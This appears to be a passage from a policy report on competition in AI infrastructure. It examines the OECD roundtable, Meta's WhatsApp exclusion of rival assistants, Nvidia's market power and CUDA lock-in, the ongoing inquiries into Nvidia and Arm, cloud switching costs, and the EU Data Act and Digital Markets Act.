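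A calculation based on one year's margins leaves out the later effects of refusing to supply a rival. Jackson and Hogg, citing the economists Fumagalli and Motta, explain that a company may accept a loss now if shutting out a rival changes the structure of the market and raises its later profits. A developer without computing power this year may not exist next year, when it might have become a serious competitor. Refusal can also backfire, since a large customer that no longer trusts its supplier has a strong reason to develop the input itself.

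Even a profitable refusal may do little harm to competition. When Nvidia bought Mellanox, which makes networking equipment for data centres, the Commission considered whether Nvidia could use Mellanox's products against competing chip suppliers. It concluded in 2019 that this would affect only a small part of the market for graphics processors, whatever Nvidia's ability and incentive, and approved the deal without conditions. China's authority was less confident and required Nvidia to supply on fair terms and keep its products compatible with others. The two authorities treated the same deal differently, so the last step, assessing the effect on competition, leaves a lot to judgement.

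### The OECD roundtable

On 4 December 2025, exactly a year before the Paris summit, the OECD's competition committee met to discuss the physical infrastructure behind generative AI, including chips, data centres, cloud services, energy and networks. Cœuré chaired the meeting. The organisers deliberately left out data and skills, so the meeting covered three of the five inputs that the Autorité later named for Paris.

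Much of the discussion concerned vertical integration, in which one company operates at two or more steps of the value chain. The economist Helena Perrone of Toulouse Business School described its benefits. An integrated company can invest in a better chip knowing that its cloud and model businesses will profit too. It can also secure its supplies and spread costs over more output. A cloud provider that designs its own chips depends less on a dominant supplier and may eventually sell those chips to others.

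Integration can also lower prices. When a supplier and a developer are separate companies, each adds its own margin, and the customer pays both. An integrated company has a reason to charge less, because each extra sale earns it both margins. In the example above, an extra sale is worth 140 to the integrated company but only 100 to an independent developer that has to buy the input. Because it can earn 140 on each extra sale, the integrated company has a reason to cut its own price as well as a reason to cut off a rival, so integration alone is poor evidence of harm.

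The risks Perrone listed were mostly forms of foreclosure: restricted or delayed access to chips and computing power, higher prices for rival developers, and priority for the supplier's own projects and partners. A company might also sell computing power and models as a bundle that customers find hard to leave. Perrone also raised the concern that a developer ordering computing power has to disclose how much it expects to need, and sometimes technical details, which it may hesitate to share with a supplier that also competes with it.

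The business delegation, BIAC, warned that hasty enforcement could discourage innovation and investment. It also argued that no single test suits every layer, because advanced chips depend heavily on patents and research, while the market for building data centres is easier to enter. That is a fair point about method, but it hardly weakens the case for examining the layers where entry is hardest.

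The OECD's *Executive Summary of the Roundtable on Competition in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2026) gives the general conclusions, as drawn up by the organisation's staff rather than agreed by all the members:

- Links between companies at different steps can be efficient, but authorities may need to examine their effects on a whole group of connected products as well as on a single buyer and seller.
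- Compatible products, clear terms of access and manageable switching costs help to keep these markets open.
- Conventional indicators may miss competition in innovation, so authorities should also consider how many capable innovators remain and what a deal does to their incentive to invest.
- Governments that subsidise chips or computing power should avoid tying themselves to a single supplier. Shared public computing power could help competition.
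- Authorities need technical expertise and regular contact with their counterparts abroad, because the supply chains are global.

These conclusions are sensible, but the evidence for them is limited. The speakers did not measure how large the efficiencies are or how often suppliers have shut out AI developers. Jackson and Hogg had found no completed enforcement action directly concerning AI infrastructure when they prepared the background paper, so the discussion relied on economic theory, merger reviews and older cases about computer chips. The OECD staff's later brief, *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026), calls for continued vigilance and cross-border cooperation.

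Perrone had argued that market power in AI, unlike in search engines or social networks, currently comes more from access to inputs than from access to users. At the end, Marc Bourreau, an economist at Télécom Paris, replied that users still matter to suppliers of computing power, which offer start-ups cheap cloud access that can make it hard for the start-ups to leave later. Perrone agreed that the balance could shift. That month, the European Commission opened a case mainly about access to users.

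### WhatsApp as a hard case

In October 2025 Meta changed the terms for companies that use WhatsApp to communicate with customers, removing competing AI assistants from the service and leaving only its own. Until January 2026, according to Agence Europe's *Meta has five days to restore free access to its WhatsApp platform* (2026), AI assistants could reach WhatsApp users in the same way as other business partners, such as online travel agencies. In March 2026 Meta offered to readmit them for a fee. The Commission considered that the fee had the same effect as the ban, as Houthoff's *A rare show of force* explains, and on 9 June it ordered Meta to restore free access.

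The order is an interim measure, which protects competition while an investigation continues. *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (Chan, 2026) reports that the order lasts until June 2029 or the end of the investigation, and that Meta could be fined up to 10% of its annual revenue if it does not comply. Meta said it would appeal, objecting that OpenAI and other very large companies would get a paid service for free at the expense of the European businesses that pay for it.

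The European Commission (2026) described WhatsApp as a route to customers, calling it a "key entry point to reach consumers", and this seems right. Without WhatsApp, a developer can still train and run an assistant and offer it through its own app or website, but it loses an easy way to reach people who already have WhatsApp open. WhatsApp is therefore not a key input for most AI developers.

Access to WhatsApp is harder to classify as an input or a route to customers when a start-up's assistant exists only as a contact in WhatsApp. The connection to Meta's system is then part of the product, and the start-up cannot buy it from anyone else. WhatsApp is a key input into assistants that work inside it, and a route to customers for AI assistants in general. The distinction matters for policy because cheaper chips or public supercomputers would not help a developer that cannot reach users. It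 matters less in an abuse-of-dominance case, since a dominant company can break the law by blocking either.

The foreclosure arithmetic applies in both situations, and here it suggests a strong incentive to exclude rivals. The earlier terms included free service messages, so Meta probably earned little from rival assistants. With a margin near zero on access, the break-even share is also near zero, and exclusion is profitable if even a few of the rivals' users switch to Meta AI. But the low margin also allows a more innocent explanation, because a company that carries heavy traffic for little or no money has a reason to stop whether or not it competes with the sender. The Commission rejected Meta's arguments that technical pressures justified the exclusion, that rivals did not need WhatsApp, and that the fee had restored access, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants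 published by EU Commission*.

Lawyers disagree about which test the final decision must meet. Steptoe's *Must Meta open WhatsApp to competing AI assistants* says the decisive question is whether access is indispensable or just attractive, much as in *Bronner*. It also notes that in 2001 the Commission imposed interim measures on the data company IMS Health, which a court suspended within months. Wolters Kluwer's *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures in its Abuse of Dominance* instead applies *Android Auto*, because Meta built its business service for other companies to use. This view is more convincing because Meta had already let AI assistants in. If the courts agree, the Commission will not have to prove that an assistant cannot survive without WhatsApp.

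The Commission could act before finishing its investigation because an interim order requires only an urgent risk of serious and irreparable harm and a prima facie infringement, meaning one that appears likely on first examination. The Commission argued that smaller developers could still challenge the large ones but might not be able to for much longer. For Android phones, it instead used ex ante rules, which are set in advance. Hausfeld's *Reaching tipping point* reports that in July 2026 the Commission issued binding measures under the Digital Markets Act on how Google must open Android to AI assistants.

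Meta's best argument may be about price. *Android Auto* allows a platform owner to ask for appropriate payment, yet the Commission ordered free access. Teresa Ribera, the competition commissioner, said Meta's fee was "not economically sustainable for competitors" but did not explain the calculation. An excessive fee can shut out a rival just as a ban can. But even if this fee was excessive, the right price was not necessarily zero, and the Commission still has to address that in its main investigation.

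## Chips and the software that runs on them

Of the five inputs on the Paris agenda, computing power depends most on a single company. Nvidia, an American chip designer, accounts for well over 70% of sales of AI accelerators by most estimates, according to The Next Web's *France's antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says*. An accelerator is a chip that can do thousands of calculations at once. Nvidia's are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first developed for video games. Training a large model takes several thousand of them. France told the OECD that one Nvidia H100 cost €30,000 to €40,000 when the Autorité studied the sector in 2024. At that price, 5,000 H100s would have cost €150 million to €200 million, before buildings and electricity.

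### From design to finished accelerator

Nvidia designs accelerators and pays other companies to make them. Chip designers use specialised software and usually combine their own work with ready-made blocks that they license, such as the connection between a GPU's computing core and its memory. Arm, a British company, licenses blueprints for central processors, the chips that run the rest of the server and pass work to the accelerator. Jan-Peter Kleinhans, a semiconductor specialist at the OECD, told the December 2025 roundtable that licensed blocks have no standard price. Each designer negotiates terms privately with the licensor, so it can't easily tell whether a competitor got a better deal.

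A factory called a foundry then builds the circuits on wafers of silicon. The foundry needs advanced machines, particular chemicals and the wafers, and often only one to three companies in the world supply each.

An accelerator also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that deliver data quickly enough to keep the processor busy. Packaging joins the processor and memory in a single module. Server makers install the tested modules in servers, and network equipment links the servers so that thousands of accelerators can work on one model.

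| Step | Main suppliers | Concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Design software | Synopsys, Ansys, Siemens | Synopsys and Ansys together had over 50% of each of three specialised markets |
| Accelerator design | Nvidia, AMD; Google, Amazon and Microsoft, partly for their own use | Nvidia has well over 70% of sales |
| Manufacture of leading accelerators | TSMC, Samsung | Two suppliers able to produce at scale |
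| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Three suppliers worldwide |

The figure for design software comes from South Korea's competition authority, which approved the merger of Synopsys and Ansys in March 2025 only after the two companies agreed to sell businesses in those three markets.

The step with the fewest suppliers is not necessarily where a supplier has the most reason to shut out a customer. TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry, makes chips for other companies and sells none of its own, so it gains little by weakening a chip designer. At the roundtable, Taiwan's delegation said this business model was relevant to any assessment of foreclosure. Nvidia, by contrast, sells software and network equipment as well as chips, and owns stakes in cloud companies that compete with its other customers.

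### CUDA and the cost of changing chips

Most developers write their models in a framework such as PyTorch or TensorFlow, which works with several makers' chips. The framework passes each operation, such as multiplying two large tables of numbers, to a lower layer of software from the chip's maker, with routines tuned to that chip. Nvidia's layer is CUDA, which is proprietary, and AMD's is ROCm. The two are not interchangeable.

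A developer who uses only the framework's standard operations may be able to switch chips with fairly little work. But many write their own CUDA routines to make a model run faster, and they would have to rewrite these for another chip, check that the model still gave the same results, and tune it again, since code that works on a new chip may run slowly. At the roundtable, Japan's competition authority said that when a chip is closely tied to one cloud service, switching chips can also mean switching cloud providers. The businesses it consulted disagreed about how serious this problem is. Some thought switching was practicable and said that certain cloud providers compete by making it easier.

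The size of the customer probably explains some of the disagreement. Suppose that rewriting the software costs €10 million, and that a rival's chip does the same work for €28,000 instead of €35,000. The customer saves €7,000 per chip, so it has to buy about 1,430 chips to recover the cost of the rewrite. After that cost, a company that buys 50,000 chips is €340 million better off, while a start-up that buys 500 is €6.5 million worse off. If the rival's chip were 20% slower, the customer would need 25% more of them to do the same work and would save nothing on chips.

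CUDA can therefore lock in a small developer but barely restrain a very large one. It also becomes more useful as more people write for it, because new customers can find more ready-made code and more engineers who know it. The economist Marc Bourreau described this as an indirect network effect that helps explain Nvidia's share. None of this is unlawful in itself, since programmers chose CUDA largely because it worked well. The advantage might shrink if automatic tools made it much cheaper to rewrite code.

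### What Nvidia's profits show

Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, 103% more than a year earlier. Data centres brought in $107.6 billion, or about 93% of the total. Net income was $65.3 billion, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). The gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of the products, was 74.8%, so Nvidia sold its goods for about four times what they cost to produce.

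Economists often measure market power with the Lerner index, *L* = (*p* − *c*)/*p*, where *p* is the price and *c* is the cost of producing one more unit. Strong competition pushes the price down towards that cost and the index towards zero. For a company that sets its price to maximise profit, *L* also equals 1/*ε*, where *ε* is the percentage of sales it would lose by raising the price by 1%. Using Nvidia's gross margin as a rough estimate of *L* gives an *ε* of about 1.3. On this estimate, few customers would leave Nvidia after a small price increase, which suggests that they don't see other chips as close substitutes.

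Research costs explain only a small part of Nvidia's gross profit, though a chip designer has to pay them long before it sells anything and the gross margin leaves them out. In the previous quarter Nvidia had revenue of $96.2 billion and operating expenses, including research, of $8.2 billion. Its adjusted operating profit was $64.0 billion. Investors can also reasonably argue that the company took risks in earlier years, when nobody knew whether the market would exist.

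The shortage of chips is a better objection. When buyers want more than the factories can produce, prices rise to whatever the keenest buyers will pay, even if several sellers compete. The true cost of serving one more customer is then what another would have paid for the same chip, so the simple formula overstates market power. Margins that stayed this high after supply had caught up would be much stronger evidence of market power. Nvidia expects its gross margin to fall to 71–72% in the next quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), but a drop of that size could just as easily come from more expensive memory or a new generation of products as from competition.

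High profits also do not prove abuse. American law allows a company that gained its monopoly lawfully to charge what customers will pay. EU law forbids unfairly high prices, but authorities seldom bring cases over them, partly because they would have to work out a fair price.

### The suspected practices

The French authority has not publicly detailed its allegations, PYMNTS notes. France told the OECD in general terms that Nvidia's position could encourage supply restrictions, unfair contract terms and discrimination. *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026) describes an American investigation that covers how Nvidia sells its chips and whether it pressured buyers. These descriptions could cover several practices, each of which would require different evidence.

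Tying doesn't describe complaints about CUDA very well, though it is the usual label for them. To establish tying, an authority would have to show that the chip and the software are separate products, that customers who want one have to take the other, and that this shuts out competitors. Nvidia could argue that they are one product, because a GPU is of little use without software to program it. The authority might do better with a complaint about compatibility, for instance that Nvidia used licence terms or withheld technical information to stop CUDA programs from running on other chips. The *Android Auto* judgment could partly support such a complaint, because Nvidia opened CUDA to outside programmers, but only for use on its own chips.

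Network equipment is easier to treat as a separate product, because data centres can buy it from other suppliers. An authority would need evidence that customers who wanted only the chips could not get them, or had to wait longer or pay more. Nvidia would probably answer that the parts work better together, and Kleinhans said that AI performance increasingly depends on the whole system. South Korea dropped a similar concern about bundling when it reviewed the merger of Synopsys and Ansys, partly because customers tended to combine the best products from different suppliers and international standards kept those products compatible.

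The allocation of scarce chips is the most plausible concern on economic grounds, because a supplier loses little by turning a customer away when another buyer is waiting. France told the OECD that the largest technology companies can negotiate preferential agreements with suppliers such as Nvidia to obtain chips even during a shortage. It also mentioned worries that Nvidia's investments in specialised cloud companies such as CoreWeave could affect access to GPUs. LeMagIT's *La menace d'un procès antitrust pèserait sur Nvidia* (2026) reports that Nvidia's financing of smaller cloud companies, which helps them buy its chips, may expose it to an antitrust suit.

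To prove discrimination, an authority would have to find customers in comparable positions, show that Nvidia treated them differently without a good reason, and show that this put some of them at a competitive disadvantage. Order records and internal messages would matter more than economic theory. A large order, early payment or a data centre ready for delivery could justify priority. Favouring smaller cloud companies may even help competition by giving developers an alternative to Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Perrone raised this possible benefit at the roundtable.

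Discounts for loyal customers are harder to assess, because a lower price normally benefits the buyer. Suppose a buyer needs 100 chips at a list price of 100 and has to get at least 80 from the dominant company because of its software. The company offers 10% off the whole order if the buyer takes all 100. The full order then costs 9,000, while 80 chips at the list price cost 8,000, so the last 20 cost the buyer 1,000, or 50 each. A rival has to match that price to win them. In general, the price a rival has to match is *p*(1 − *d*/*k*), where *p* is the list price, *d* is the discount and *k* is the share of the order that the rival could win.

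If a chip costs 60 to make, an equally efficient rival would lose money at a price of 50, and the discount could shut it out. If the chip costs 25, roughly what Nvidia's gross margin implies, the rival could match that price and still make a profit. The discount in this example would have to exceed 15% before the rival lost money. High margins therefore make this abuse harder to prove, although they may help an authority prove market power.

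The European Commission fined the chipmaker Intel €1.06 billion in 2009, largely over such discounts. The EU's General Court annulled the fine in 2022 because the Commission had not properly shown that the discounts could exclude an equally efficient competitor, and the Court of Justice upheld that ruling in 2024. Neither the French nor the American authority has published an allegation about Nvidia's discounts.

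### The inquiries into Nvidia and Arm

The French inquiry has made the most publicly known progress. In September 2023 the Autorité's investigators, with a judge's permission, searched the premises of an unnamed company "in the graphics cards sector", according to Evertiq's *Nvidia's French office raided*. Press reports identified the company as Nvidia, and heise's *AI* reports that Cœuré later confirmed the investigation concerned Nvidia. In its annual report for 2024, the Autorité de la concurrence (2025) described the inquiry as ongoing. According to The Next Web, the inquiry centres on Nvidia's investments in cloud companies and on reliance on CUDA.

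On 9 July 2026 Umberto Berkani, the Autorité's general rapporteur, told reporters that "we are nearing the end of the investigation", according to Reuters' *French competition authority's Nvidia probe nearing end*. He gave no date for a decision and did not say whether charges would follow. His staff must either close the case or formally accuse Nvidia in a statement of objections. If they accuse it, Nvidia could reply in writing and at a hearing, and the Autorité's board would then decide. This stage often takes a year or more. Nvidia has previously said it complies with the rules and competes on merit.

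The maximum fine is 10% of worldwide turnover. If Nvidia meets its forecast for the last quarter, its revenue for the 2027 financial year should be about $424 billion, which would make the maximum fine about $42 billion. An actual fine would very likely be far smaller, since the Autorité's penalties in 2025 totalled €379.3 million. An order to change contracts or supply technical information could matter more to competitors than a fine. The Autorité can also accept binding commitments instead of imposing a fine.

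The US Justice Department has been investigating Nvidia's conduct since Joe Biden's presidency. It is also examining a $20 billion deal in which Nvidia licensed technology from the chip designer Groq and hired its founder. The department has sent Nvidia a formal request for information about Groq, according to *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* (Stanciuc, 2026). It has also asked about Nvidia's planned purchase of the AI platform Hugging Face. In November, the news site Semafor reported that the antitrust inquiry was continuing, with no sign of plans for criminal charges, according to *美国司法部对英伟达启动多项调查* (杨, 2026).

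The inquiry into Arm, which came to light in May 2026, is newer and concerns an earlier step in the chain. Bologa (2026), in *AI Antitrust*, writes that the FTC is reportedly investigating whether Arm is exploiting its control of essential processor designs while competing in data-centre chips. Arm used to earn its money mainly by licensing designs to other companies, so it had reason to want their chips to succeed. Once it sells its own chips, it may gain by giving those companies worse terms or later access to new designs.

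The FTC would have to show that Arm has monopoly power over blueprints that its customers cannot readily replace, and that it used this power to exclude competitors. Designers can switch to other processor architectures, including the open standard RISC-V, but they would have to redesign chips and adapt software. American law generally leaves a company free to choose its customers, so the FTC would have a stronger case if Arm had worsened the terms of existing licensees than if it had refused new ones.

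### The evidence against lasting market power

The best evidence for Nvidia's case is that its largest customers design their own accelerators. Google trained its Gemini models on its own chips, called TPUs. Amazon has Trainium for training models and Inferentia for running them, Microsoft has Maia, and Meta has its own designs. Google also rents its TPUs to cloud customers and has recently tried to sell the latest ones outright, which could limit what Nvidia can charge even companies that don't design their own chips.

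How much these chips reduce Nvidia's market share depends on what counts as the market. Sales figures leave out chips that a company designs for its own data centres. Suppose Nvidia sells 75 of every 100 accelerators on the open market, and cloud companies produce another 50 for themselves. Nvidia's share is then 75% of sales but 50% of all accelerators. EU courts usually treat a share of 50% or more as evidence of dominance, so the definition could matter a good deal in a close case. A start-up that Nvidia turns away could use chips that Google rents out, but would get little help from chips that Google uses only internally.

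Nvidia's sales figures give a rough idea of how far its customers have switched to other chips. In the latest quarter it sold $60.1 billion of data-centre products to the largest cloud and internet companies, according to secwatch.observer, and $47.5 billion to smaller AI cloud companies, industry and other businesses. Sales to the second group rose by 195% in a year. Data-centre revenue as a whole rose by 110%, which implies that sales to the first group rose by about 70%. The large companies have the best alternatives, and their purchases may have grown more slowly because their own chips took some of the work, although the smaller customers also started from a lower base. The large companies still spent $60 billion in three months, which suggests that their own chips are far from fully replacing Nvidia's.

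AMD is the other main supplier of accelerators, and the large cloud companies already buy from it. Its best prospects may be in running models, where Japan found stronger competition and where speed and energy efficiency matter more than computing capacity. Specialised designers such as Cerebras and SambaNova offer further alternatives. Bourreau concluded that the market was highly concentrated but potentially contestable. However, Nvidia's share of data-centre GPUs had stayed fairly stable while the market grew rapidly, according to the Commission's 2024 review of Nvidia's purchase of the software company Run:ai.

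Developers can also use fewer chips. Some models save a lot of computing by activating only part of their network for each question. In January 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a low-cost model that performed nearly as well as the best ones. Cheaper training lets more companies enter the market, but Nvidia's revenue has doubled, which shows that total demand for its chips has not fallen.

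All these alternatives depend on the same limited manufacturing capacity. Google's and AMD's accelerators need high-bandwidth memory from the same three suppliers as Nvidia's, and only TSMC and Samsung can make leading accelerators at scale. Another good design gives customers more choice but adds no factory capacity. Nvidia's commitments to buy supplies rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter. Such commitments can encourage suppliers to expand, which would eventually help everyone. But if suppliers expand slowly, the commitments may leave competitors without enough manufacturing capacity for their own designs.

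## Cloud services, data centres and electricity

Most AI developers rent their chips from cloud providers, which charge by the hour and also supply the building, power, cooling and maintenance. France's note to the OECD explains why this has become the usual way to train a model. Training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, cost more than $78 million. Few developers could pay for the equipment up front, and newer chips might soon make it obsolete. Renting also means that developers' costs vary with the amount of computing they do.

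Public supercomputers are a partial alternative. Researchers can use France's Jean Zay machine for free if they contribute to open science, for example by publishing their results. Access is temporary, so a company could train a model there but not run a service for customers. In 2024 the Autorité recommended that Europe invest in more of these machines and let companies pay to use them, with priority for research.

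### The large providers

Three American providers, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, rent out most of the world's cloud infrastructure. The market researcher Synergy Research Group estimated their worldwide shares for the third quarter of 2025. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) published figures for the UK in July 2025, and the Autorité's 2023 opinion on cloud computing included figures for France.

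| Market | Amazon | Microsoft | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| World, cloud infrastructure, third quarter of 2025 | 29% | 20% | 13% |
| United Kingdom, cloud infrastructure, 2024 | 30–40% | 30–40% | 5–10% |
| France, infrastructure and development platforms, 2021 | 46% | 17% | not given |

The three rows measure slightly different things, and the French figures are old. All three rows include ordinary storage and computing, so they are only a rough guide to who rents out AI accelerators. Specialists such as CoreWeave also compete in that business.

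Amazon plans about $220 billion of capital spending in 2026, Alphabet (Google's parent company) up to $205 billion and Microsoft about $170 billion, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). Some of this pays for things other than data centres, such as Amazon's warehouses, but the total of about $595 billion is more than twice the €200 billion that the EU's InvestAI initiative hopes to mobilise from all sources. Newcomers will find it hard to match this spending, though the added capacity should eventually bring prices down if the three companies keep competing.

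### How customers become tied to a provider

Lock-in often begins with the free credits that cloud providers give start-ups to spend on computing and other services. Google, for instance, has offered AI start-ups up to $350,000. While the credits last, a start-up's engineers build their product around the provider's tools, so switching providers is expensive by the time the start-up has to pay. France told the OECD that AI start-ups receive particularly large credits. The credits also let young companies train models they could not otherwise afford. Umberto Berkani, the Autorité's general rapporteur, told a parliamentary inquiry in May 2026 that the Autorité's view of the credits was nuanced (Assemblée nationale, *Commission d'enquête sur les dépendances structurelles et les vulnérabilités systémiques*, 2026).

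The technical obstacles to switching cloud providers vary widely by service. A customer who rents a bare server can usually find a similar one elsewhere. Automated machine-learning services, which train a model on data the customer uploads, are the hardest to leave. Some never give the customer the finished model, so a customer who leaves has to rebuild it from scratch. A company that adapts an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, avoids this problem because it can run its version on another provider's machines, but it may still depend on the first provider's databases and security tools.

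Large customers often sign committed-spend agreements, promising to spend a set amount in return for a discount. If a company commits $10 million over three years, must pay any shortfall, and expects to use only $9 million of services, another $1 million of services from that provider would cost it nothing extra. A rival could not undercut the provider on that portion. The CMA concluded in 2025 that these agreements were not harming competition at the time. The commitments help the provider plan its capacity, which is a legitimate reason for a discount.

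Providers also charge egress fees for moving data out of their cloud, usually by the gigabyte, although moving data in is normally free. These fees discourage customers from leaving or using two providers at once.

Software licences can have a similar effect. Since 2019 Microsoft has made some of its programs, such as Windows Server, more expensive to run on its largest rivals' clouds than on Azure. The CMA found that this weakened Amazon and Google as competitors. The higher prices would barely affect many AI developers, because training systems normally run on Linux, but they matter more to companies that buy AI. For example, a hospital that keeps its records in Microsoft's database software may find it cheapest to store them on Azure, and then most convenient to run AI on them there.

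The parliamentary inquiry's rapporteur, Cyrielle Chatelain, raised a more extreme complaint about the virtualisation company VMware, citing price increases of up to 800% after Broadcom bought it. Berkani could not discuss the case, which the European Commission had handled, but pointed out that approval of a merger does not protect a company from a later abuse case. The conditions attached to that merger dealt with compatibility for Broadcom's competitors and did not protect customers from price increases.

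### What it costs to leave

Suppose a start-up stores 500 terabytes with AWS in Europe and wants to move it all to a competitor in one month. The table uses the standard prices AWS published in 2025 for sending data from its main European regions to the internet. It counts 1,000 gigabytes to the terabyte and ignores a small free allowance.

| Data moved | Price per gigabyte | Cost |
|---|---|---|
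| First 10 terabytes | $0.09 | $900 |
| Next 40 terabytes | $0.085 | $3,400 |
| Next 100 terabytes | $0.07 | $7,000 |
| Remaining 350 terabytes | $0.05 | $17,500 |
| Total | | $28,800 |

Suppose also that the start-up spends $200,000 a month on computing, and that the competitor would charge 10% less, saving it $20,000 a month. Four engineers need three months to adapt the software. At $15,000 a month each, that costs $180,000. The start-up then runs both services for a month while it tests the new one, which adds $180,000. Including the egress fee, the move costs $388,800, and the start-up recovers the money in a little over 19 months. Without the fee, it would take 18 months.

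In this example, the fee is only about 7% of the cost of leaving, and credits and commitments make a bigger difference. If the competitor offered $350,000 in credits, the start-up would break even in about two months, so credits can help a customer leave as well as discourage it from leaving. But if the start-up still had to spend $1 million under its agreement with AWS, it would do better to stay for another five months and use up the commitment.

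Amazon, Google and Microsoft have waived egress fees since early 2024 for customers who leave altogether. The fees matter more to a developer that keeps its data with one provider and rents accelerators from another. Sending 100 terabytes a month to the second provider would cost $7,800 a month at the same standard prices. During a chip shortage, a developer may have to rent accelerators from whichever provider has them, and it pays egress fees if its data is stored with a different one.

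### Why the authorities turned to regulation

The Autorité examined many of these practices, particularly credits and egress fees, in its cloud opinion of June 2023. Three years later it had not brought a major abuse case over them against any of the large providers. Berkani explained to the parliamentary inquiry that the law requires an authority to show that one company dominates a particular market, which is difficult when three companies share 80% of it. He deliberately called the large providers "preponderant" instead of dominant. He said that if they compete with one another and have not colluded, an authority needs a different law to intervene.

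The EU's Data Act, which has applied since 12 September 2025, gives cloud customers a right to switch providers. A provider can demand no more than two months' notice. It must then normally complete the switch within 30 days, or within seven months if it can show that 30 days is technically unfeasible. From 12 January 2027 it may not charge for the switch. A customer who uses two providers side by side may still have to pay for moving data between them, but only what the transfer costs the provider.

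The Data Act also deals with technical obstacles. Providers of basic infrastructure must take reasonable steps to help the customer get comparable results from the new service. Providers of more elaborate services must offer open interfaces and let customers export their data in a common format. But the customer still has to adapt its own software, and the Act does not ban fixed-term contracts or penalties for ending them early. In the example, the Act would abolish the $28,800 fee and leave most of the other $360,000, although better interfaces should gradually make the engineers' work easier.

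France had gone further on credits with SREN, a 2024 law on the digital economy that restricts how providers may offer them. By May 2026 the government had not adopted the decree needed to apply that part of the law. According to Berkani, the Autorité had worried that a purely French rule would force companies to make complicated adjustments when the European rules took full effect in 2027. He noted that providers were already changing their exit fees in preparation, and expected credits to become less of an issue as the date approached. This may be optimistic, because a start-up that spent its credits on one provider's proprietary tools still has to replace them when it leaves, even if it pays no exit fee.

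In July 2025 an inquiry group at the British CMA finished a long investigation of the cloud market and found that competition was not working well. It reported that fewer than 1% of customers switched provider each year. A low rate can reflect satisfaction, but the group also found that egress fees and technical differences kept customers from switching. It recommended that the CMA consider giving Amazon and Microsoft "strategic market status", a designation that allows the authority to write rules of conduct for a particular company. The CMA must open a separate investigation before it can impose this status.

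### Amazon and Microsoft under the Digital Markets Act

On 18 November 2025 the European Commission opened three investigations into cloud services under the Digital Markets Act (*Commission launches market investigations on cloud computing services*, 2025). Two concern whether AWS and Azure should count as gatekeepers. The third concerns whether the Act's existing duties can deal with unfair practices in the cloud.

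AWS and Azure do not meet the Act's usual numerical thresholds, which include 45 million monthly end users in the EU. That test suits a social network better than a cloud service, whose direct customers are mostly businesses. The Commission can still designate a company after an investigation if its service has a significant impact, is an important gateway between businesses and their customers, and holds an entrenched position.

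On 25 June 2026, the European Commission's *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026) provisionally concluded that both services qualify. The Commission cited their size, their large and settled customer bases, high switching costs, and investments that seemed to have far outpaced those of competitors. It also found that a provider's AI tools and partnerships had become a decisive factor when customers choose a cloud, and that AWS and Azure appeared to keep much of the new demand inside their own ecosystems. If this is right, lock-in from ordinary cloud services gives the two companies an advantage in AI, because customers will often run AI where their data already is.

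Amazon objected that the Data Act already regulates cloud services comprehensively and that a second layer of rules would deter investment. Microsoft complained that the Commission was ignoring "the growing power of Google Cloud and Gemini", according to Foo in *EU targets Amazon, Microsoft cloud units for Big Tech "gatekeeper" rules*. Amazon's argument is strongest on switching between providers, where the two laws clearly overlap. But the Data Act does not stop a provider from favouring its own AI models over those of a rival that rents its servers. Although Google has a smaller cloud business than the other two, it has a leading model and its own chips. It would probably gain customers if rules weakened the market position of AWS and Azure. That could help competition for some years, but Google could later become a third gatekeeper for the Commission to regulate.

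Bloomberg reported that the Commission intended to designate both services as gatekeepers in November 2026, though the timing could slip (cited in Stan, 2026, *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November*). Two unnamed sources also told Reuters that the designations were coming (cited in Pritchard, 2026, *EU Set to Name AWS and Azure Gatekeepers Under the DMA*). By 6 December the Commission had announced no decision. Once designated, the companies would have six months to comply. A gatekeeper that breaks the rules faces a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide sales, or 20% for repeated breaches.

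Several of the Act's duties would help AI developers. A gatekeeper may not use its business customers' non-public data to compete with them. This would partly address a concern raised at the OECD roundtable, that a developer ordering computing power reveals its plans to a competitor. A gatekeeper also may not make it disproportionately hard to end a contract. Other duties suit cloud services poorly because lawmakers wrote them with phones, app stores and search engines in mind. For example, the Act's main duty to let other companies' products work with a gatekeeper's system covers operating systems and virtual assistants. Designation alone might therefore change less than its supporters hope, which makes the third investigation important. The Commission planned to finish it in about 18 months, by roughly May 2027, and can then update some of the duties without new legislation.

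France has pressed for changes to the Act itself. In September 2025 the French authorities, working with the Autorité, submitted several proposals to the Commission's review. On the day the cloud investigations opened, France and Germany jointly called for greater contestability and fairness in cloud and AI markets, meaning that newcomers should have a real chance against established companies. France told the OECD that the investigations were in line with its proposals. The proposals did not necessarily prompt the investigations, as the Commission had its own reasons to look at the cloud.

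National authorities can help to enforce the Act, and the Dutch authority is working with the Commission on all three cloud investigations. The French authority, despite its interest in the subject, passes what it learns to the Commission and does not open its own investigations. Berkani told the parliamentary inquiry that the authority had received powers to investigate under the Act but no extra staff, and had lost five posts in two years. According to Chatelain, the association Cigref, which represents large French companies and public bodies that buy digital services, complained to the authorities in 2021 and had seen no tangible result.

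### Electricity as an input

The accelerators that developers rent need data centres with enough electricity to run them. Data centres use about 1.5% of the world's electricity, according to the Autorité's study of AI and energy, and AI could help raise their consumption to 945 terawatt-hours a year by 2030. The International Energy Agency estimated their 2024 consumption at about 415 terawatt-hours. An annual consumption of 945 terawatt-hours is equivalent to an average load of about 108 gigawatts.

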